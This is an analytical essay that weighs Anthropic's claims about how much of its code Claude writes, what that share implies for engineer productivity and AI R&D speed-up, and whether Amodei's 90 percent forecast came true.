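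That is a poor result, but the standard was high. The paper describes a successful technique, and most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably don't produce anything worth publishing. The test also covers only one invention so far. Even so, the agents were bad at finding an idea worth coding, although they could already write all the code for their experiments.

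## What the share of code says about productivity

If AI writes 90 percent of the code, people write the other tenth. That would mean engineers get ten times as much done only if they did nothing but write code and every line took the same effort.

### Speeding up part of a job

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

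Here *p* is the share of the original total time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spending 16 of them (40 percent) on coding and 24 on other work such as investigating bugs, planning and meetings. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the 16 hours shrink to 1.6 and the same work takes 25.6 hours, making the engineer 1.56 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 24 hours, so the engineer could be at most 1.67 times as productive. To become ten times as productive, the engineer would have to finish everything in four hours, which would also require eliminating at least 20 of the 24 hours of other work.

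Lines also differ in how much effort they take. An engineer might spend a morning on three lines that determine which customers get a refund, then ten minutes on 200 lines of routine page layout. If AI writes mostly the easy lines, 90 percent of the lines might account for only half the coding effort.

| What AI changes | Hours for the same work | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 1.00 |
| All coding becomes free | 24 | 1.67 |
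| AI writes 90 percent of the lines, which held half the coding effort | 32 | 1.25 |
| The same, but prompting and review take 2 extra hours | 34 | 1.18 |

The two extra hours are 5 percent of the original week. If prompting and review took eight extra hours instead, the gain would disappear, even though AI would still write 90 percent of the lines. In METR's 2025 study, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI.

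Amdahl's law also applies to whole companies. As Anthropic produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. The company says its staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

### What the formula leaves out

Engineers can run several agents at once instead of waiting for each to finish. By itself, this only brings them closer to the limit of 1.67, because the other 24 hours of work remain. To exceed that limit, agents have to help with the rest of the job, as Claude already does when it investigates a crash or tests a fix. If agents also cut the 24 hours to 12, the limit would rise to 3.33.

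The formula also assumes a fixed list of work, but people use Claude for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

It's hard to say how much productivity that adds. If overseeing the fixes took the engineer a full month, one could say the engineer worked 48 times as fast as usual. But Anthropic presumably didn't think fixing the errors was worth four years of someone's time, or it would have assigned someone to do it. The fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's work, but still well worth a month of supervision.

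### Greenblatt's guess and a reader's objection

In an October 2025 Redwood Research post disputing Amodei's 90 percent claim, Greenblatt also argued that having AI write 90 percent of Anthropic's code would probably make engineers much less than ten times as productive. He guessed that they would be less than twice as productive.

His main reason was that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises the AI-written share much more than it raises useful output. He also thought the gain would be especially small if staff were using Claude as much as possible to learn how to use it well or to test their company's product. An engineer with either motive might give Claude a task that would have been quicker to do by hand.

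A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post argued that if the 90 percent referred to committed code, such a small gain would mean that the quality of Anthropic's code had gone way down. At good companies, engineers are responsible for what they submit, even when an AI wrote it. The reader would have been "pretty surprised" by a gain of less than about fourfold.

Review keeps out a lot of bad code, but well-written code can still be worth little. For example, a dashboard that two people open once may have no bugs. The fourfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. If AI helped only with coding, and reduced coding time to zero, coding would have to take up 75 percent of an engineer's time for output to quadruple. Greenblatt's guess was more plausible for October 2025, when Claude did less of engineers' other work.

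### Anthropic's eightfold and fourfold figures

Anthropic's June 2026 article gave much larger numbers. Engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, and research staff estimated that AI had quadrupled their output.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Extra tests, for example, add lines without adding features. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so staff have little reason to pad their code.

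Anthropic describes the figure as the increase for "the typical engineer", but according to Kwa, a researcher at METR, it is a mean (Kwa 2026). A few heavy users can raise a mean substantially. Suppose ten engineers each used to merge 100 lines a day. If nine of them now merge 300 and the tenth merges 5,300, the mean has risen eightfold, but the typical engineer's output has only tripled.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Limiting the question to those projects should exclude most of the dashboards and other extras, which makes the poll a better measure of productivity than lines of code.

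The estimated productivity gain depends on people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's objections to an earlier Anthropic staff survey included the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Surveying 130 people helps with the sample size but doesn't make the answers better calibrated.

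Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter way to interpret the claim. AI quadruples productivity only if Anthropic would do equally well without AI but with every technical employee working four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain that large "very unlikely".

People asked how much more they achieve with AI may also be reporting how much faster they work. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed and the same ratio of value to speed applied to them, their fourfold estimate would correspond to about 1.9 to 2.7 times the value. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of its respondents' estimates, so even these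 lower numbers may be too high.

Anthropic also reported that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026, though not everyone agreed. Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. If Claude's code is now about as good as human code, the eightfold increase in merged lines is less likely to be junk. But the evidence for this is mostly staff opinion. Even if bugs per line stay the same, engineers who merge eight times as many lines also merge eight times as many bugs.

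### Estimating productivity from eight times the code

The simple version of Amdahl's law can't fully explain the eightfold figure. It assumes that every piece of work needs the same mix of coding and other tasks. If coding took 40 percent of an engineer's time, speeding up coding alone would let the engineer finish at most 1.67 times as much work, and so merge at most 1.67 times as many lines. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many. Either they now do work that involves more code, or they get less value from each line, or AI has sped up their other tasks too.

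Kwa's estimate starts from the first possibility, that the mix of work has changed. (It represents his personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.) He wanted to know the uplift, meaning how many times more useful work a person produces with AI than without it. His simplest model is a standard one in economics, called Cobb-Douglas:

useful output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that people spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, the uplift is *M*^β. For a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83. If they used to spend 40 percent of their time coding, as in the earlier example, the uplift would be about 2.3.

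In this model, more code always increases useful output, but with diminishing returns. If β is one half, doubling the code raises useful output by 41 percent. Raising it another 41 percent requires doubling the code again, which takes twice as many additional lines as the first doubling.

The model also makes an assumption about how well code can substitute for other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa tried a more general model in which this substitution can be easier or harder, and got almost the same answer:

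| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Time spent coding afterwards | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1, as in Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute, people spend most of the time they save on other tasks, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to still produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their week coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel almost exactly when the increase in code is about 7.4-fold, and Anthropic's is close to that.

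A bigger problem is that a line of code today may be worth less than a line in 2024. In METR's 2025 study, programmers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If the central estimate holds for Claude at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold one. Kwa combined this adjustment with a version of the model in which AI speeds up high-stakes code less than low-stakes code, and got an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

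Two other problems could lower it further. Kwa's colleagues at METR generate plenty of code that is barely useful, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. And researchers may spend more time on code than is good for their research, because coding with AI is fun.

Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably more than twofold, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. One of his reasons is that lines of code per person kept growing after AI was already writing most of the code, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Newer Claude models don't seem to be much wordier than earlier ones, so wordiness probably doesn't explain most of that growth. This argument is reasonable, though the claim about newer models is anecdotal. His model also assumes that AI helps only with code, which would make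 the estimate too low.

Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6 for late 2025, which fits Greenblatt's guess of less than twofold. The uplift depends on how much the total amount of code grew and what the new code was worth. The calculation doesn't use Claude's share of the code.

### More code without much more software at 718 firms

Anthropic's engineers and their access to new models are unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies ordinary companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and roughly 300 million work events, such as commits, completed tasks and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026.

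The firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that had adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. If code output grew 35 percent at the adopters and 5 percent at the others, for example, the estimated effect would be roughly 30 percent.

The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm bought agents depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which plausibly had little to do with how fast the firm was growing. The results could still be wrong if many firms reorganized their engineering teams at the same time as they bought agents.

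Coding agents increased lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The older assistants, which suggest code while an engineer types, had smaller effects of 12, 9 and 5 percent, of which only the effect on commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the tasks and whole projects that teams marked as complete in Jira, a program for managing work. A task counted only after its code was in use. The estimated effects of agents on these measures were positive but small, and not statistically significant. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. They also found no evidence that teams were simply taking on bigger tasks.

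Much of the extra code seems to have been held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revisions. Suppose a team can write and review 100 changes a week, and agents let it write 130. If each review now takes 10 percent longer, the team can review only about 91 changes in the same time, so it would have to spend more time on review to finish even 100.

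The study doesn't show that agents are useless. Some valuable work, like small internal tools, may never appear in Jira. The results are also averages over whole firms, including engineers who rarely use the tools, and much of the data comes from before the strongest agents existed. Anthropic's gains are probably larger, partly because Claude already does much of the company's code review.

The AI-written share of code is a poor measure of productivity. For the same 30 percent increase in code, the share would be 23 percent (30 of every 130 lines) if engineers typed as much as before and agents wrote only the extra lines, but 100 percent if agents wrote everything.

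### Whether AI progress has sped up

An uplift for researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor than the uplift itself, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labor raised to the 0.55 and computing power raised to the 0.45. With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.5 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

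Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of improving AI. The report also found that some components were being automated but that people remained involved.

AI could have contributed even though progress didn't speed up. If improvements get harder to find over time, progress would slow down unless something made up for it, and AI might be doing that.

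By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the safety report, because AI can be a major factor without making progress faster than before, and things may also have changed in the intervening weeks. But the report is probably better evidence about the pace of progress, since its finding came from a formal assessment of this question and his remark came from an interview.

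Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work rose during 2026. In April, according to Kwa, it said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that the speed-up was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. In August, Benzinga reported, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the pace was double what it would be without AI. It was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

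The company was less sure in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of the August report that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since a reader could take "less than two" to mean 1.2.

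METR published its own assessment in November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) specifies that the comparison is with a year earlier.

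The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on work without clear answers could have sped up less.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase. This figure is unrelated to the 80 percent of merged code that Claude writes. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

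METR's doubling and Anthropic's "less than two" have different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier pace, when staff were already using Claude, while Anthropic compared it with that of a hypothetical company without AI. Both could be right if some of the speed-up had causes other than AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

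METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The bigger limitation is how much evidence Anthropic redacted, which it said was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even publishing all of it might not have narrowed the range by much.

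## How supporters and critics read the number

Arguments over Anthropic's percentages are usually about whether Amodei's March 2025 forecast came true, whether the figures show AI building itself, and whether outsiders should trust them.

### Whether the forecast came true

Amodei thought AI would be writing 90 percent of "the code" in three to six months, so by September 10, 2025 at the latest. Anyone grading the forecast has to decide whose code he meant and which of it counts.

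If Amodei meant all code, not just Anthropic's, his prediction was wrong by a wide margin. Claude gave it an F when The Information asked for a grade around the deadline. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. Claude's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but people in the industry said similar things. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, could believe 90 percent for user-facing code but thought the share was much lower for back-end code. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded that the industry-wide change hadn't happened.

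It is unclear whether Amodei's forecast was about the whole industry or only Anthropic. He named no company and was talking about jobs in general, which suggests he meant the industry. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt assumed that Amodei meant Anthropic and called this the charitable interpretation.

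Even so, Greenblatt concluded after seven months that the forecast had failed. He estimated that Claude wrote about half of the lines merged across the company. The forecast could be correct only under a looser standard, such as counting every useful script or looking only at the teams that used Claude most.

Greenblatt also estimated how badly Amodei's prediction missed. "Three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, which he took to imply a 65 percent chance of success within six months and a 35 percent chance of failure. Greenblatt had expected failure, and he thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, a modest margin. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the rival's probability, which here means giving failure a 70 percent chance.

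The twelve-month part of the forecast said only what "may" happen, so it is hard to prove false. Krieger nonetheless treated the forecast as vindicated in February 2026, five weeks before the twelve months were up. According to ITPro, he recalled that "people thought it was crazy" and said Anthropic had already been seeing that trajectory.

Krieger's "effectively 100%" supports the forecast if one counts only leading products. It doesn't support it for the whole company, since Anthropic's spokesperson had just given a range of 70 to 90 percent. It also doesn't show that the forecast was met by its deadline the previous September, because Krieger was describing "right now" in February.

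John Gruber, who had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, defended it in *Claim Chowder*, published on Daring Fireball on March 13, 2026. He wrote that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of all new lines, but he thought Amodei had wrongly made this sound as if AI would simply take over the coding people already did. People might be writing about as many lines as a year earlier, while AI added ten times as many for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. In that case AI's share would be 10 out of 11 lines, or about 91 percent.

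A survey by LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, provides evidence against Gruber's guess. Among respondents who could answer, 52 percent said AI tools had helped with no more than a quarter of their organization's new code, and only 4 percent said the share was above three-quarters. But the survey counts organizations, while Gruber was estimating lines of code, so they could both be right if a small number of people generate enormous amounts of code. In companies with fewer than ten engineers, 45 percent of respondents said more than half of their new code came from AI tools.

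The table gives the most likely answers to whether AI was writing 90 percent of the code at each date.

| Date | Merged lines, all of Anthropic | All useful code, or leading teams | The whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No, probably about half | Yes on a few teams; possibly for all useful code | No |
| March 2026 | Probably not | Yes on leading teams; probably for all useful code | Unlikely at most companies; possible for all lines |
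| May 2026 | Close, at "more than 80%" | Yes, by Anthropic's own estimate | Unclear |

If the forecast was about Anthropic, the fairest standard is merged lines across the company, because that is what most people would take a company's code to mean. By that standard, Amodei was at least several months late, and possibly more than eight. Counting only leading teams makes the forecast too easy to meet, since most large software companies probably have a team that lets AI write nearly everything. Still, Claude's recorded share rose from the low single digits to more than 80 percent in about fifteen months. Someone who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 and expected little to change would have been further off than Amodei.

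### Whether the number shows AI building itself

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used the share of code as part of a case that AI development is heading toward full recursive self-improvement. They said that this wasn't inevitable and hadn't happened yet. As far as it concerns code, their argument needs three premises:

1. The share is accurate, so Claude really does write most of the code.
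2. Coding is a large part of AI development.
3. The trend will continue until AI can do the remaining work too.

Greenblatt said in October 2025 that the 90 percent figure was inaccurate, and he had good reasons. His objection is much weaker against the June figure, which comes from company records and probably leaves out some of Claude's lines. Gruber's point is a bigger problem for supporters because he accepts the percentage as correct. If much of Claude's code is for things nobody would have built otherwise, the percentage overstates how much of the work people were already doing has passed to AI.

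Most critics attack the second premise. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that software was held back by product decisions, design reviews, testing, compliance and release processes, never by coding, so faster coding mostly lengthens the queue for those steps. The article cites data on 28 million automated build-and-test runs, which show a lot of activity on unfinished changes but flat or falling output on the main version of the code. It also cites Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, who said in June that writing code, writing tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) are rarely what slows work down.

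Fung's remark is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because even if coding rarely slows the team down now that Claude does it, it could have been a big constraint before. Supporters could cite the same remark as evidence of how much Claude has taken over.

In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that compilers already "write all the lines of software". A compiler turns the code people write into instructions a chip can run. If those instructions counted, machines would have been writing nearly all software for decades, yet compilers didn't make programmers unnecessary.

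Amodei himself called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion" and said people had misread him as predicting that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. In his account, AI first writes 90 percent of the lines, then all of them. It then does 90 percent of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and later all of today's tasks. Even then, he expected engineers to find higher-level work, and demand for them to fall by 90 percent only later.

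Amodei also estimated, in the same month that Krieger said "effectively 100%", that coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. With a 20 percent speed-up, twelve months of progress takes ten. That is useful, but much less than most people would imagine on hearing that Claude was writing Claude.

Anthropic's safety case that month was even less compatible with the slogan. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. Because the model had maxed out most of the tests, Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey of 16 people, which METR considered weak. If Anthropic was right, an AI can write nearly all of a company's product code without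 being able to replace a junior researcher.

Favaro and Clark reply that even if Claude doesn't choose research directions, each person can steer far more work than before by spending most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that sets direction and leaving the rest to Claude. This is a decent argument that research can get faster, but not that AI is building itself. It also depends heavily on the size of that fraction, which they don't show how to measure. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up is at most 20-fold if setting direction takes 5 percent of the original hours, but only fourfold if it takes 25 percent.

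Most of the evidence for a continuing trend comes from outside the code figures. Anthropic cites the length of software tasks that Claude can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take people. It was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic says this length is now doubling every four months across the industry, instead of every seven. In its three examples, however, growth slowed from roughly 22-fold in the first year to eightfold in the second. Three models from one company are too few to show whether progress is accelerating, and even the slower rate is very fast.

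Patel doubted that the gains were compounding. If a better coding model helps a company build the next one, the company with the best model should pull ahead, but he saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trading places every few months. Amodei answered that a 5 percent advantage had been too small to notice, that the effect would compound, and that some competitors were using Anthropic's models too. METR later found, in the autumn, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which favors Amodei's view.

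Greenblatt didn't think a high share meant full automation was close. In October 2025, his median date for AI to fully automate research engineering at the leading company was around the start of 2032, though he considered a date before 2029 plausible. That forecast predates the strongest evidence of acceleration, but a result in a footnote to the June article supports some of his caution. Anthropic tested Claude models on 127 moments when a researcher had made a strong next move, and its AI judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models did far better at moments when the researcher had gone off course.

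The accuracy premise therefore holds up fairly well, at least for merged code in mid-2026. The second premise holds for engineering but not for deciding what to research. The third may be true, but the share of code is weak evidence for it, because an AI that already writes almost every line has little room to raise its share.

### Whether to trust the number

Anthropic sells a coding agent, so saying that its own engineers use the agent for everything is good advertising. Its financial stake grew during 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that when the June figures came out, the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the registration documents, describes Anthropic's core business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals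 without recursive self-improvement. Investors who accept that plan have an obvious reason to like a high percentage of AI-written code.

Anthropic also has an incentive to play down Claude's abilities. In a risk report, the company looks safer if Claude can't do researchers' jobs. It therefore has reason to stress how much Claude does when talking to customers and how little Claude does when talking about danger, though neither incentive makes a particular number false.

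Some support has also come from outside the AI companies. Willison (2025) observed that the idea of AI writing 90 percent of code had mostly come from people selling AI tools, but that he was now hearing it from much more credible sources. One was Armin Ronacher, the creator of Flask, a popular tool for building websites. Ronacher estimated that AI had written over 90 percent of one infrastructure component at his new company. He also warned that agents make it easy to create systems that seem to work but behave unpredictably when they run. His experience shows that such shares are possible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is correct.

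Greenblatt raised the possibility that Anthropic can increase its percentage by getting staff to use Claude more. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, but engineers could still feel pressure to use Claude. In that case the percentage would still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to how often Claude was the better choice.

Greenblatt criticized Amodei's candor more harshly. He didn't blame journalists for reporting that Amodei had said "absolutely true", because Amodei never clearly corrected it, even when he narrowed the claim to many teams. Greenblatt accepted that a careful reader of the full exchange could get close to the truth, and that people often misquote Amodei. But he concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple questions of fact, especially since Amodei benefits if people think his forecast came true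 and AI is moving fast.

Greenblatt was bothered most by Anthropic's failure to admit that its prediction had been wrong. The company asks the public to trust what it says about the dangers of AI. It had also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and he worried that it wouldn't admit it if that forecast failed too. He didn't want to discourage forecasting, and said he would go out of his way to praise chief executives who made meaningful short-term predictions.

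Amodei did little to answer this criticism in his interview with Patel four months later. He said the forecast "happened, at least at some places", which is a fair qualification, but didn't mention that it came true late. He also said he had made it "eight or nine months ago", when it was about eleven. This was probably a slip, but it moves the deadline from September to November or December, when the forecast was closer to being true.

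Cherny's remarks show the same problem with informal sources. In June he told a Fortune conference that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code". That October, InfoQ put the figure at roughly 90 percent. He may have been rounding up, or InfoQ's number may have been old, but nobody outside the company can tell.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the figure somewhere more credible, such as a system card (the report on testing and safety that comes with a new model), and to say exactly how it measured the share and what it counted. He said he believed specific, precise claims in system cards because they have more safeguards against falsehoods.

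The June disclosure gave him about half of this. Anthropic named a unit, a scope and a month, separated merged code from scripts, and described two ways the count might be too low. This was far more informative than anything its executives had said on stage. But "more than 80%" could mean 81 or 89, and Anthropic didn't explain how its software decides which lines are Claude's. It also published the figure in an article arguing for a particular view of AI's future, rather than in a system card. In the formal document that followed, the August risk report, Anthropic described the share only as a "large majority".

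Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares, is more formal still. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so a well-defined percentage there would deserve more trust than one from an interview. The French technology site LeMagIT covered the filing in Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). The headline gives no unit, and "Claude's code" could mean one product or all the software around the model. Journalists often choose the bigger of two figures. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the leaders' estimate in June, although the article also gave the measured figure of more than 80 percent.

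No outside audit of the share seems to exist, though one wouldn't have to be expensive. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could pick 400 merged lines at random, each from a different change, and trace who wrote them. If the true share were 80 percent, the sample's estimate would usually be within about 4 points of it. The evaluator could also report how many lines had no clear author, which might be more informative than the percentage.

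### Whether this is just counting lines again

David Curlewis, who has worked in software since the late 1990s, thinks an audit would check the wrong thing. In *Lines of code got a better publicist* (2026), he asks the reader to imagine two senior developers fifteen years ago, one of whom writes 40 percent more lines than the other. He argues that sensible people wouldn't conclude from this that the first developer was better, but would ask what the code did for customers, revenue and reliability. Curlewis says the industry spent decades learning this, yet now advertises the share of code written by AI.

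Curlewis contrasts the claims about AI-written code with an older claim by GitHub that developers finished tasks 55 percent faster with its Copilot assistant. People criticized the study behind GitHub's claim, but the claim was about results, so evidence could show it was wrong. Curlewis argues that the new claims can't be shown wrong in the same way, because the AI-written share can rise whether or not anything gets better. He is concerned because companies use such numbers to plan staffing. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut more than 40 percent of its workforce, over 4,000 people, and gave AI as a central reason.

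*Lines of code got a better publicist* is right about value but goes too far in saying that the claims can't be wrong. A percentage with a clear scope can be wrong, and Greenblatt gave good reasons to think one of Amodei's was. Curlewis is also fairer to Anthropic than his title suggests. He praises it for publishing a randomized trial in which developers who used AI scored 17 percent lower on understanding the code they had just written and showed no statistically significant gain in productivity.

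Other programmers object that more code can be bad. ploeh blog (2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1988 that people should think of lines of code as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced", since somebody has to maintain them. The Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) similarly criticizes companies for reporting only the numbers that go up, which it calls marketing. It cites an analysis of over 300,000 AI-written commits, in which more than 15 percent introduced at least one quality problem and nearly a quarter of those problems stayed in the code long-term. Without a matching figure for human commits, though, these figures don't show that AI made the code worse.

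In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code* (2026), Willison defends counting lines if the quality of the code stays the same. He says that before agents, 200 lines of finished, working code was an incredibly good day for an engineer, and 50 or 60 was normal, so a thousand lines of the same quality would be a meaningful improvement. He thinks producing that much takes a lot of skill, and that the new limit is how much code a person can keep track of. His defense applies to output per engineer, however, and has little bearing on the AI-written share. Two companies could each have a share of 90 percent while one produced ten times as much good code as the other.

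The better defense of the share is that a flawed measure can still show a trend. If a company's software detects only nine-tenths of the lines Claude writes, true shares of 20, 40 and 80 percent would appear as 18, 36 and 72 percent, which are too low but still double each time. Greenblatt himself thought some versions, such as the share of merged lines, were worth tracking because they have some predictive value and are easier to measure than the total speed-up.

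The percentage can show change over time only if the company keeps counting the same way. Anthropic's public statements don't use a consistent measure. They go from 90 percent to "effectively 100%" and back down to more than 80 percent, which would suggest that Claude took over almost all of the coding and then did less of it. The June article is more useful because it compares the company's merged code before Claude Code with its merged code in May 2026, although the measuring software probably missed most of the code that people pasted from chatbots in the early period.

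Anthropic could fix much of this by using the same method every quarter to measure and publish the share of merged code that Claude writes. These figures would be most informative while the share is well below 100 percent. Once it gets close to 100 percent, the share of whole tasks that Claude completes, which Amodei considers a harder standard, would have more room to change.
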